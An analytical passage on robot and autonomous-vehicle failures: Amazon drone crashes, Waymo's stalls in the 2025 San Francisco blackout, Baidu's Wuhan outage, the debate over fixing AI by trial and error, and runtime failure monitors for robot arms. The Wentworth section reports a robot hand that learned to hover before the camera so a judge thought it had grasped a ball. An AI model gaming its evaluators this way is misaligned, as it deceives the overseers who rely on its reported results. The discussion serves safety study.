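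Leaving the motors on also carries some risk. On 21 February 2025, Amazon was testing how an MK30 makes an emergency landing. Staff placed a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above the MK30. The MK30 descended to avoid the other drone, hit the cart and came to rest on the ground. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025), it then made an unplanned vertical climb, began to oscillate and crashed. The NTSB attributed the accident to the MK30's failure to stay clear of the cart. It did not explain the climb, so it is unclear whether the software had registered the landing. The December accident was different because the motors stopped in the air.

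### The pause and the FAA's approval

Amazon paused its customer deliveries in Texas and Arizona on 17 January 2025, 32 days after the December crashes. Chain Store Age quoted Amazon spokesperson Sam Stephenson as saying the crashes were "not the primary reason" for the pause. Stephenson also said deliveries would resume once the FAA had approved the software changes. It may have been reasonable to keep flying for that month if the customer drones did not yet have the faulty update, but Amazon has not said which software version they were running.

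Amazon said it paused flights mainly because of dust. Flights near Phoenix had shown that dust could interfere with an altitude sensor and, in extremely rare cases, produce a wrong reading of the drone's height above the ground. Amazon stressed that this had never caused "an actual safety issue". That may be true of dust, but a wrong height reading had brought down two MK30s a month before the pause. Airborne dust can reflect a laser pulse much as raindrops do, so the two problems were probably closely related, even if Amazon discovered them separately.

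Kudrna later told Bloomberg that Amazon had used multiple sensor inputs to "eliminate the possibility" of an accident caused by a wrong lidar reading. She declined to describe how the system works. Adding inputs is the right kind of repair, because it should protect against false readings from any source. How well it works depends on which inputs Amazon chose. Dust or rain that causes the lidar to fail could also affect a downward-facing camera, but it would not affect a barometer.

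The FAA gave its approval on 12 March. Claims Journal reports that the agency approved the updates themselves. The FAA's statement in FLYING's *Amazon Drone Delivery is Back in Action* says only that the agency approved a demonstration test plan that "validates numerous software updates, including updates to the altitude sensing systems". Approving a plan means agreeing on how Amazon will prove that the software works, not judging the results. Amazon said that the FAA had also authorised the improved drones for service, and it announced their return on 31 March, after a pause of about ten weeks.

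FLYING reports that Amazon evaluated the improvements in more than 5,000 test flights. Amazon's own account gives a total of 5,166 test flights "to date" in a passage about developing and testing the MK30, so the total probably includes many flights with earlier software. Amazon did not say how many flights it made with the repair installed.

The published tests also have little to do with the December fault. Staff sensibly tested for other dangers by stopping individual motors, flying aircraft at the drone, putting up a crane in its path and leaving toy cars at its delivery spot. A direct test of the repair would feed the software false ground readings at different heights, check that the motors kept running, and then repeat the landings in real rain and dust. Amazon may have done this for the FAA, but neither has published the results.

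The FAA's involvement still gave the public a protection that the robotaxi repairs lacked, because Amazon had to satisfy an outside body before it resumed deliveries. This requirement made Amazon's return much slower than Zoox's, which took nine days after its Las Vegas crash.

### A crane in Arizona

None of the known crashes since the MK30 returned to service appears to have been caused by another false landing signal. The most serious failure of Amazon's procedures came on 1 October 2025 in Tolleson, Arizona, where two drones hit the same crane nine minutes apart.

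Amazon's ground crews scanned the surrounding area for obstacles twice a day, in the morning and around midday. That morning they scanned at 6:58. The crane was already at the building site, but its crew raised it only between 7:30 and 8:00, according to NTSB (2025). The operator estimated that its tip was about 197 feet above the ground, and the drones' planned route was at about 200 feet. The first drone hit the boom at 9:49, and its battery caught fire on the ground.

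The first drone's last recorded altitude was about 200 feet, but the crane operator put the impacts at 150 to 165 feet. The difference is the only sign of another altitude error, and a weak one, because the operator was estimating where a fast-moving drone struck the boom. Even if the drone's altitude was exactly right, three feet is far too small a margin above a crane. The simplest explanation for the impacts is that Amazon planned the route using a survey that was out of date within an hour.

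The second collision would have been easier to prevent. The first drone's data ended at 9:49:03, and the second left the base at 9:56:25, according to the NTSB (2025) report on that aircraft. Amazon had more than seven minutes to hold it on the ground. A rule that stops all launches along a route when a drone disappears there would have prevented the collision, even if nobody knew about the crane. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, argued that two crashes into one obstacle within minutes pointed to a systemic problem.

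Amazon paused deliveries near Phoenix and planned to resume them on 3 October, two days after the crashes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Resume Drone Deliveries Near Phoenix After Crashes* (2025). The NTSB's factual reports do not give a probable cause. Amazon has not explained why the drones failed to avoid this crane, although it had tested their own obstacle detection against one.

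### Two cables and an apartment building

Two later accidents were more like each other than like the crashes in Oregon. One happened on 18 November 2025 in Waco, Texas, when an MK30 clipped an internet cable as it climbed away from a customer's yard. The collision damaged its propellers, but the drone made an emergency landing. The FAA opened an inquiry, while the NTSB considered the event too minor to investigate.

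A year later, on 20 November 2026, an MK30 delivered a bottle of shampoo to a yard in Huntington Woods, Michigan (Jackson and Cooper, *Amazon drone crashes into garage after delivering shampoo*, 2026). It then hit a fibre-optic cable while climbing and lost a propeller, according to The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable*. The drone came down on the roof of a neighbour's outbuilding and became tangled in power lines. Amazon said nobody was hurt. The FAA and the NTSB are looking into the crash.

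In both cases the drone was under power and climbing when it hit the cable, so the collisions don't cast doubt on the altitude repair. Both times, the MK30 failed to avoid a thin cable near a house. Amazon says its planning system draws routes around known obstacles such as buildings and power lines, but an internet cable to a single house may not be on any map. A thin cable is also hard for the drone's cameras to detect because it occupies very little of an image.

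The crash in Richardson, Texas, in February 2026 is harder to classify. An MK30 hit an apartment building while flying vertically and fell to the ground. Amazon began an investigation but has not announced a cause. A resident quoted in BGR's *Amazon Drone Failed Miserably And Crashed Into An Apartment Building* (2026) said the propellers were still moving after the fall, which suggests the software had not switched off the motors. Amazon started deliveries in Kansas City a few days later.

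### Which parts engineers can repair by conventional means

Amazon has not disclosed which parts of the MK30's software it trained on data and which parts its engineers wrote by hand. The usual practice in robotics, together with what Amazon says each part does, allows a reasonable guess:

| Function | Probable type of software | How engineers can repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding that the drone has landed | Written rules | Change the rule, add a sensor or add a plausibility check |
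| Switching to the backup flight computer | Written rules | Correct the code and repeat the switchover test |
| Planning routes around known obstacles | Written rules and a map | Update the map and survey the area more often |
| Recognising people, toys or cables in camera images | Learned | Retrain with more examples, then test old and new cases |
| Choosing a clear spot for an emergency landing | Learned recognition with written rules | Retrain the recognition or demand a larger clear area |

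The December fault almost certainly belongs in the first row. Engineers could find the change that caused it, restore the old lidar setting, and write a rule that prevents a single false reading from stopping the motors. They could then test that rule with every combination of sensor readings that matters, because the few sensors each have a limited range of values.

Nobody can list every way a cable might appear against trees, brick or a grey sky. If the learned recognition misses cables, more training images should help, but engineers can't inspect the model to confirm that it will detect the next one. Conventional measures can still reduce the danger. Amazon could survey each yard for overhead cables before the first delivery and refuse addresses where a cable runs too close to the drone's path. It could also make the drone climb along the line of its descent, which it has just flown without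 hitting anything.

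## The San Francisco power cut of 2025 and failures across a whole fleet

One faulty update brought down two Amazon drones within four minutes. Robots in a fleet can also stop together when their software is working as designed, as Waymo's robotaxis did across a large part of San Francisco during a power cut on 20 December 2025. According to Fortune (2025), a substation fire had cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the customers that the utility PG&E serves in the city. Many traffic lights went dark.

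### How a cautious rule created a queue

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns. They usually do this on their own, but sometimes a car sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits at the intersection for a reply. Waymo introduced these checks early in its deployment, and wrote in its blog post about the outage, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), that they had worked well in smaller power cuts.

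The fullest figures come from Waymo (2026), a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of the company's cars spent some time in the affected area. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and Waymo saw no notable problems at them for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above normal and the assistants fell behind. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

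A queue like this can grow quickly once requests arrive faster than the assistants can answer them. In a made-up example, the assistants can handle 12 requests a minute. At 10 requests a minute, few cars wait long. At 15, the queue grows by three cars a minute, so after 55 minutes 165 cars are waiting and the next car to ask will wait about 14 minutes. Stalled cars also slow the traffic around them, which may cause other cars to ask for help.

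Lost connections may have been a second cause. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, which would have made it harder for cars to reach an assistant. Waymo's accounts give the number of requests as the cause and don't mention lost connections. The cause affects the choice of repair, because hiring more assistants shortens the queue but doesn't help a car that can't connect.

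The CPUC counts a "stoppage event" whenever a car stands for at least 120 seconds and cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo logged 1,593 of them in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, almost two for each car. More than 96 per cent ended when the car drove on by itself, and staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the rest by hand. The total includes stops caused by ordinary congestion, so it overstates the trouble at dark signals by an unknown amount. (An account by SFCTA, the county's transport planning agency, has over 1,500 robotaxis stalling, which mistakes stops for cars.)

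### Blocked ambulances and a busy hotline

San Francisco's own records show what the stops meant for other people. The city's transport agency compiled them for the CPUC in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Combined with Waymo's filing and the mayor's text messages, which the San Francisco Chronicle obtained and Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) republished, they give this sequence:

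| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About noon | The first traffic signals go dark. |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic, and have to move it. |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts to recall some cars because its own sites have lost power. Emergency dispatchers begin calling its hotline. |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation surge. |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out. A stalled Waymo car on its route delays it by 40 minutes. |
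| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers ask Waymo to move a car that is keeping a fire crew from a fire near Grant Avenue. |
| 5:46 pm | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, about the same car. |
| 5:53 pm | A dispatcher is still on hold with Waymo about it. |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service. |
| 6 to 8 pm | Reports of robotaxi incidents to the city peak. |
| 8:24 pm | Mawakana tells Lurie that all the locations he listed are clear, and that staff had cleared them before 7 pm. |

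The city identified 42 separate incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stalled Waymo cars blocked public transport, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes. Both Waymo and the city have reason to think these counts are incomplete, because dispatchers and drivers had more urgent work than reporting incidents. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved by hand, while the city documented at least four.

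The hotline failed for much the same reason as the confirmation checks. Dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold, and one dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. The power cut also left the city with less time to help the robotaxis just as they needed more help, because its emergency operators were taking about 40 per cent more calls than on an average day and the fire department's calls were up by 58 per cent.

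The city had already had trouble reaching Waymo on 8 June 2025. During an activation of the city's emergency centre that day, dispatchers called the Waymo hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without an effective response. According to SFMTA, Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from Mayor Lurie. During the power cut six months later, dispatchers were on hold again and Lurie again sent texts.

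### What Waymo changed

Waymo now has an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that staff can act sooner. It can also mark a region as having a blackout, so that the software treats dark signals there as likely and the cars request confirmation less often. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and described more training for hotline staff and a system for ranking problems by urgency. SFCTA records that the company would not say how many remote assistants it has per car, how long the stalled cars had obstructed traffic, or when it would have more capacity to respond.

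Marking the blackout is a sensible repair because it removes unnecessary requests when assistants are busiest. But it also removes a safeguard. If one in 1,000 confirmation checks used to stop a car from pulling out at the wrong moment, dropping 5,000 checks in an evening would allow five such errors. Waymo has not published how often assistants told a car to wait, which is the figure that would show how much safety the checks provided. (As the school-bus violation of January 2026 showed, assistants make mistakes too.)

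Outside experts disagreed about how much the cars should rely on remote confirmation. Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco told the Chronicle that the cars could have kept traffic moving if they had not needed this extra layer. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, wanted it strengthened. She called for federal rules that guarantee backup remote operations during a catastrophic failure, according to *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail. Both could be right. Cars should need less help at dark signals, which they generally handle well, and operators should still have spare staff for situations that nobody has programmed.

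Waymo cars kept getting stuck in San Francisco. During the July 2026 holiday, cars idling in gridlock ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). In November, Waymo paused its service there because several cars had caused jams on streets flooded by a storm (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). These events show that a fleet can get stuck for reasons unrelated to traffic lights, but not that the repair for dark signals failed.

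Waymo told the CPUC that the power cut had raised no safety issue for the commission's rule-making to address. The city disagreed and asked for compulsory emergency plans that would expand with the size of the fleet and that city agencies could test in exercises. In a later letter about a different Waymo request, CPUC (2026) notes that its staff had asked the company for more information on rider safety during operational disruptions.

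### More than 100 stalled cars in Wuhan

A stoppage with more cars known to be stuck at once happened in China three months later. On 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 cars were affected (The Express Tribune, 2026). Police said nobody was hurt, although Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions videos of some cars that other vehicles had hit from behind.

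Some passengers had trouble getting help here too. According to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), a Chinese news report, one passenger said that the system cut off the emergency call each time he pressed the button, and that customer service answered only after he had phoned more than 20 times. Another got through in seconds, was told there was a network fault, and let herself out.

The official response was much broader than California's. Baidu stopped taking orders throughout Wuhan, and the central government stopped licensing new robotaxis for all companies, including competitors whose cars had kept running, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Authorisations had resumed by late July, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026). Apollo Go returned to Wuhan in August, but only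 in outlying districts with simpler traffic.

Police suspected a system failure, and Chinese reports describe a fault in Baidu's cloud, the central computers that the cars connect to. Baidu had not disclosed the cause or the repair by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Keeping the cars out of the busy centre limits the disruption if they stop again, but it does little to prevent another stoppage if the fault was in the cloud, because a car in a quiet suburb presumably depends on the same central computers.

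### Why robots in a fleet fail together

At a dark traffic signal, some human drivers are too timid and others too bold, and one driver's confusion doesn't spread to 800 others. Waymo's cars share their software, so they tend to hesitate in the same situations. They also share a pool of remote assistants and a hotline. Apollo Go's whole Wuhan fleet may have depended on a single cloud service.

Sharing support staff makes sense as long as cars need help at different times. If 800 cars each need an assistant 1 per cent of the time, independently of one another, an average of eight need help at once, and 20 assistants are enough more than 99.9 per cent of the time. If a power cut makes one car in ten ask for help at the same moment, there are 80 requests and 60 cars have to wait. An operator could have years of data showing that 20 assistants are enough and still have only a quarter of the staff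 it needs during a power cut. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event affects many cars at once, just as rain can impair a whole set of identical sensors.

Some of the stalled robotaxis in San Francisco were also blocking other robotaxis, according to Stanford CIS, so somebody had to move them in the right order. An assistant who handles each request separately may tell a car to go when the car in front can't move.

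Waiting at an intersection is often a reasonable minimal risk condition for a single car, because other drivers can steer around it and an ambulance can take another street. This depends on the other streets being open. Suppose an ambulance can choose among three routes and a stalled car blocks each of them 1 per cent of the time. If the blockages are independent, all three routes are blocked on one trip in a million. If a power cut raises the chance for each route to 50 per cent, all three are blocked on one trip in eight. Cruise's crash in 2023 showed that pulling over can be the wrong response for a single car. In the power cut, stopping was defensible for each car, but the city had to deal with all the stopped cars at once.

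Engineers who assess a stopping rule should therefore ask what happens if every car in the district applies it in the same hour. Philip Koopman told Reuters that regulators should respond to the blackout by demanding some proof that robotaxis would cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could simultaneously knock out traffic signals and the phone network, block roads and start fires that crews must reach quickly.

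### The case for learning from failure

After the power cut, Waymo's engineers found out why things had gone wrong and changed the system, as companies usually do in these cases. Many people expect AI in general to become safe in this way. The best-known advocate of this view was Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist who wrote about risk.

Days after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Wildavsky (1979) defended trial and error in *Trial Without Error* against people who wanted guarantees of safety in advance. He argued that requiring such guarantees would block every new technology, since nobody can prove that no harm will ever occur. It would also leave existing technology more dangerous than it needs to be, because fewer trials mean fewer mistakes to learn from. He called the ability to recover from the unexpected "resilience" and the attempt to prevent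 harm before it happens "anticipation". He thought a society needs both, but that trying to prevent every conceivable harm uses up the money and skill needed to recover from harm that nobody foresaw.

Commercial aviation is the usual evidence for this view. In 1954 two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners in service, broke up in flight within three months of each other. Investigators put a Comet fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure until the metal cracked, and aircraft designers have allowed for that kind of fatigue ever since. Many later crashes also led to lasting improvements because of flight recorders, independent investigators and compulsory repairs to every aircraft of a type. The risk of dying on a commercial flight has fallen more than tenfold since the 1970s. Schulman, who studies organisations that run hazardous systems with very few accidents,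 likewise considers managing error essential to their success.

Trial and error explains less of aviation's safety record than it seems to, because aircraft also go through years of analysis and testing before they carry passengers. When that work misses a fault, people can die before it is repaired. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia after its flight-control software, responding to false readings from a single faulty sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down. Investigators noticed the fault after the crash, and regulators told pilots how to respond but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. Less than five months later, before the new software was ready, a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia. The two crashes killed 346 people.

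Wildavsky's own writing also contains a good objection to applying his argument to robot fleets. He preferred to spread risk over many different sources, and said he would want to limit nuclear power if it were about to dominate the energy industry. A fleet of identical robots concentrates risk in one piece of software. Wildavsky and Weiner had already accepted in *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978) that people must anticipate trouble instead of reacting to it where a slight error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe. His reasoning favours several robotaxi companies with different software and gradual updates over one large fleet that changes all at once.

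### The case against relying on it

John Wentworth, who researches AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people want), criticizes the strategy, common in most fields, of trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth (2022) reasons that if this works for advanced AI, humanity will probably survive, because companies and engineers will repair the problems they see. He concludes that the danger lies mainly in cases where the process breaks down. He is writing about AI that could kill everyone, which no robotaxi can do, but several of the breakdowns he describes could happen in a robot fleet.

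Repairs can hide problems. Wentworth imagines a manager who rewards programmers for reducing error messages on a dashboard. The programmers make the software fail silently, so the dashboard looks better but customers are no better off. He fears the same result from training an AI system to earn high ratings from people. In one experiment, a robot hand learned to hover between the camera and a ball so that the human judge would think it had grasped the ball.

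Waymo's repair carries some of this risk. The company wants its cars to make fewer confirmation requests during a blackout, and these requests are easy to count. But the number will fall whether the cars become better at handling dark signals or merely become overconfident, like the Zoox car in Las Vegas. Telling which has happened requires data on how safely the cars cross dark signals.

Testers miss some failures because they don't know what to look for, or because the harm takes too long to appear. Leaded petrol made engines run smoothly, and a laboratory test would not have revealed how decades of exposure damaged people's brains. A power cut is much more visible, but its effect on a large fleet is hard to predict. Waymo's checks worked in smaller outages, which gave little warning of what would happen when hundreds of cars needed help.

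Critics of the essay reply that Wentworth distinguishes too sharply between cases where repair works and cases where it fails. One commenter proposed a continuous scale, where each improvement in finding and fixing faults raises the odds of success. Wentworth answered that companies will fix visible faults anyway, so researchers should focus on hidden ones. That is a fair point about priorities, but it doesn't establish his stronger claim that relying on repair is almost certain to fail for human-level AI. He says his examples mainly convey the intuitions behind that claim.

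Beren (2022) probably gives the best answer in *Creating worlds where iterative alignment succeeds*, which is to change the circumstances so that people can make mistakes without much harm and learn from them. Avoiding trial and error altogether isn't realistic, because long chains of reasoning go wrong without experiments to correct them. San Francisco's proposal for emergency exercises would apply this approach to robotaxis. Waymo could tell half of its assistants to stop answering for 20 minutes on a quiet night, with staff standing by, and learn what happens to the queue while no ambulance is waiting behind it.

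### Which conditions the power cut met

Repairing each failure can keep a system safe if people notice the failures, the failures are survivable, only a few happen before the repair, and people can stop the machine. The power cut is a useful test because it met some of these conditions much better than others.

The stalled cars were obvious, and within days Waymo had traced most of the trouble to the confirmation checks. It was harder to notice the problem in time. Dispatchers started calling nearly three hours before Waymo suspended its service, and they had already had trouble with the hotline in June. Waymo also kept the number of stops confidential at first. At a CPUC conference on 9 January, its representative acknowledged only a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout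 timeline* (2026). Waymo released the total three weeks later, but the city still doesn't have the locations and durations of the stops, which it wants for its disaster planning.

The city's filing doesn't attribute any death or injury to the stalled cars, but the city was partly lucky. The filing doesn't say why the ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late had been called, and a delay that long can easily be fatal. The same number of stalled cars on evacuation routes after an earthquake could do far more harm.

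The power cut did not meet the condition that few failures happen before the repair. With an ordinary fault, one car makes a mistake, engineers correct the software, and the rest of the fleet does not repeat it. During the power cut, the fleet logged 1,593 stops in 11 hours. Even if most had ordinary causes, the rest happened too close together for engineers to learn from the first and prevent the others. The harm such a failure does before anyone can repair it depends largely on the size of the fleet. Waymo had just over 2,500 cars at the time and listed 4,488 in its recalls of November 2026, so the next shared failure could involve many more cars.

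Waymo could also suspend its service, but this did not immediately clear the streets. Reports to the city peaked in the two hours after the suspension, when cars were still standing at intersections or trying to get back to their depots through heavy traffic. A city with hundreds of stalled robotaxis needs a way to move them out of the road that still works when the traffic lights are out, the phone network is down and the remote assistants are busy.

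## Detecting failures in robots that run learned policies

A robot arm's failure can be much harder to notice than hundreds of stalled robotaxis. For example, the arm may close its gripper just beside a cup and then carry nothing to the shelf. Its motors, cameras and computer all work, so conventional fault handling detects nothing wrong. Researchers have therefore built runtime monitors, separate checks that run while the robot works and raise an alarm when failure seems likely. In laboratory tests, the best monitors catch most failures, but they also interrupt many runs that would have succeeded. They perform worst on unfamiliar tasks, where they are most needed.

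### From camera images to motion

A learned policy is a model trained on data that turns sensor readings into robot actions. Developers usually train a robot arm's policy by imitation. A person guides the arm through a task many times, and the model learns to reproduce the person's movements in similar situations. When the robot is running, the policy uses the latest camera images and joint positions to produce an action chunk, which is a short sequence of future movements. The arm carries out the first part of the chunk, the cameras take new images, and the policy produces a new chunk.

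Many policies start each chunk as random numbers and refine them step by step into a plausible movement, much as AI image generators make pictures. The randomness is useful because a task often has several good solutions. If some demonstrators reached round an obstacle on the left and others on the right, a policy that averaged their movements would drive the arm into the obstacle.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) also takes an instruction in words, such as "put the cup to the upright position". Developers start with a large model trained on images and text, add a part that outputs movements, and train the combined model on demonstrations of many tasks. According to *SAFE* (2025), which introduces a monitor of the same name, these models succeed in 80 to 90 per cent of attempts at tasks they were trained on, but in only 30 to 60 per cent of attempts at new tasks.

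A policy produces a chunk of actions for any image, including one unlike anything in its training data. If a block is larger than those in the demonstrations, the policy may still move the arm smoothly, but to the wrong place. Small errors also build up, because a slightly misplaced gripper gives the camera a view that no demonstration contained, which makes the next chunk worse. Even without this build-up, an arm with a 1 per cent chance of ruining the task in each of 50 successive chunks fails on about four runs in ten.

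In the SAFE experiments, two models missed their grasp but continued to the placing movement. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows how varied a single policy's failures can be. The policy only had to put a square on a peg. In failed attempts, the square slipped out of the gripper early or late, ended up on the peg at one of three wrong angles, or never left the table. Engineers could write a check for each of these failures, but a different task would need new checks.

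### Setting the alarm threshold

At every step, a monitor computes a score that should be higher when failure is more likely, and it raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The monitor interrupts good runs if the threshold is too low and misses failures if it is too high. The monitors FAIL-Detect, FIPER and SAFE set the threshold by conformal calibration, a statistical method that needs data only from successful runs.

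Suppose engineers collect 99 successful runs and want false alarms on no more than 5 per cent of future successful runs. They record the highest score in each run, because one alarm at any moment is enough to interrupt it, and sort the 99 scores from lowest to highest. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula in its appendix for the threshold's rank in that list. Here the rank is (99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th lowest score.

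A new successful run brings the total to 100. If all 100 took place under the same conditions, the new run is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 (lowest score) to 100. It scores above the threshold and sets off the alarm only if it ranks from 96 to 100, a 5 in 100 chance. This holds whatever the score measures.

For *n* runs and a false-alarm target of *δ*, the rank is (*n* + 1)(1 − *δ*), rounded up. A 5 per cent target therefore needs at least 19 successful runs. With ten, the rank would be 11th smallest, but there are only ten scores. The 5 per cent is an average over all the sets of 99 runs the engineers might have collected. For the set they have, the true rate will usually be between 2 and 10 per cent.

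This guarantee puts no limit on missed failures, because the calculation uses no failed runs. A monitor that ignored the robot and drew one random number per run would meet the 5 per cent target exactly, but would catch only one failure in 20.

The guarantee also stops holding when conditions change. If the warehouse gets new lighting, the counting argument no longer applies, and a successful run may score higher than all of the original 99. Updating the policy can have the same effect because the repaired robot moves differently from the one that produced the calibration runs. Engineers who repair a policy should therefore expect to recalibrate its monitor.

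### Three monitors compared

Published tests mostly use two measures. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures the monitor flags and the share of successes it does not flag. ROC-AUC is the chance that the monitor gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so it does not depend on the threshold for raising an alarm. Guessing gives 50 per cent on both measures, but they are not interchangeable.

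| | FAIL-Detect | FIPER | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Camera images and robot state | The same, plus a batch of possible actions | The policy's internal features |
| Training runs | Successful only | Successful only | Successful and failed |
| Simulated tests | Four tasks | Three tasks | Two sets of tasks, three types of VLA |
| Tests on real robots | A pair of Franka arms, two tasks | A Franka arm and a wheeled robot with an arm, one task each | A Franka arm, 13 tasks |
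| Accuracy | Balanced accuracy about 76% simulated, 74% real | Balanced accuracy 78% over all five tasks | ROC-AUC on the real arm 87% for familiar tasks, 64% for new ones |
| False alarms | Target 5%; at times most successes after conditions changed | 35% of successes, or 16% with a stricter threshold | Above target in three of five test settings |
| Time of alarm | On average before a successful run would have ended | On average 30% of the way through the time limit | Often before a person watching the video would have stepped in |

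#### FAIL-Detect

Failed runs are hard to collect because they can damage the robot, and no collection covers every way to fail. FAIL-Detect learns only from successful runs and treats departures from them as possible failures. Its most consistent score, logpZO, uses a network trained to turn observations from successful demonstrations into random noise. The score is the sum of the squares of the network's output values, which are unusually large when an observation is unfamiliar.

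Xu and colleagues tested it on real robot arms in two tasks, folding a red towel and righting a fallen cup before wiping up the spill. They then changed the first task by starting with the towel crumpled and a blue spatula beside it, and the second by replacing the white wiping towel with a green one. With thresholds set under the original conditions, most of the scores they tried performed worse, and some flagged nearly every successful run as a failure.

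Xu and colleagues argue that many of these successes were slow or jerky and perhaps ought to count as failures. Counting them that way makes sense for an operator who wants an early sign of trouble, but one who just wants towels folded would lose a lot of output. Thresholds set separately for each new scene worked better, but they require successful runs from that scene, which were scarce. In five of the eight hardware settings, the researchers had only 12 to 18 successful runs for setting the width of the threshold band, fewer than the 19 needed for a strict 5 per cent guarantee.

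The accuracy figures in the table are also a little higher than a user should expect, because they average the results of whichever of several possible scores did best in each setting. A user would have to choose one score in advance.

FAIL-Detect's alarms tend to come as something visibly goes wrong, such as when the square slips from the gripper or two arms drop a hammer while passing it between them. An alarm at that point can stop the arm from continuing with an empty gripper, but it comes too late to prevent the drop. Xu and colleagues also found that the scores sometimes depended on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, and little on the images.

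#### FIPER

An unfamiliar scene, such as one with a towel in a new colour, does not always make a robot fail. FIPER, the monitor that Römer and colleagues built, therefore raises an alarm only if the scene is unfamiliar and the policy's choice of action is also uncertain.

The method measures unfamiliarity with two networks that read the same observation. One has random, fixed settings. Engineers train the other to match the first network's output on observations from successful runs. The unfamiliarity score is the difference between the two outputs, which is small for familiar scenes and larger for new ones.

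To measure indecision, FIPER has the policy generate many action chunks for the same observation. It divides the space around the arm into cells and computes the entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of chunks that put the gripper in a given cell. Simple spread would be misleading, because if half the chunks pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, they lie far apart even though the policy has two clear plans. If each half falls in a single cell, the entropy is only 1. Sixteen cells with equal shares give 4, a sign that the policy has no clear plan. FIPER adds up both scores over a short recent period so that a single odd image doesn't set off the alarm.

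Across the five tasks, which included folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair, FIPER caught 91 per cent of failures but also flagged 35 per cent of successes, well above the target of 1 to 10 per cent. These were the best overall results, and they came from a sensitive type of threshold that the conformal guarantee doesn't cover. With a threshold that the guarantee does cover, FIPER caught 72 per cent of failures and flagged 16 per cent of successes, and the average alarm came 47 per cent of the way through the time limit. The 16 per cent is still above the target, most likely because the tests deliberately included altered objects and starting positions.

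Römer and colleagues chose the type of threshold and the length of the recent period that worked best across these same tasks, so results on a new task could well be worse. Balanced accuracy varied widely, from 66 per cent for sorting blocks to 96 per cent for pushing the chair, which had only 20 test runs.

The alarm times also look earlier than they are because they are given as a percentage of the time limit. On the chair task, the limit was 22 steps but an average run lasted eight. An alarm at 27 per cent of the limit comes at about the sixth step, when many runs are nearly over.

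FIPER raises an alarm only when both signals are present, so it misses cases where a policy encounters an unfamiliar scene but confidently chooses a wrong action, because the entropy stays low. The Zoox robotaxi's confident misprediction in Las Vegas was this type of error. Raising the alarm on either signal would catch such errors, but with the sensitive threshold that version flagged 95 per cent of successful runs.

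#### SAFE

FAIL-Detect and FIPER learn one task at a time, which doesn't suit a VLA that may receive an unfamiliar instruction. SAFE is meant to work across tasks. It feeds the numbers in the VLA's last layer, just before the model converts them into movements, to a small network that estimates how likely the run is to fail. In some simulated tests, the numbers from failing runs fell into the same region even when the tasks differed. Engineers train the network on successful and failed runs, labelling only how each one ended. The calculation adds less than a millisecond per step.

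The harder test, on a real arm, used 13 tasks, including closing a drawer and unfolding a cloth, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each. The researchers left three tasks at a time out of training to see how SAFE did on new ones. Its ROC-AUC on these was 64 per cent, the best of any method they tried, but closer to the 50 per cent expected from guessing than to the 87 per cent on familiar tasks. In simulation SAFE had reached 78 per cent on new tasks. *SAFE* suggests that the real tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common.

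With one model in simulation, SAFE predicted 40 per cent of the failures after the first step. The arm had hardly moved by then, so the network had probably learned which starting layouts the model handles badly. A warning this early is still useful, because the operator can skip the task before anything breaks.

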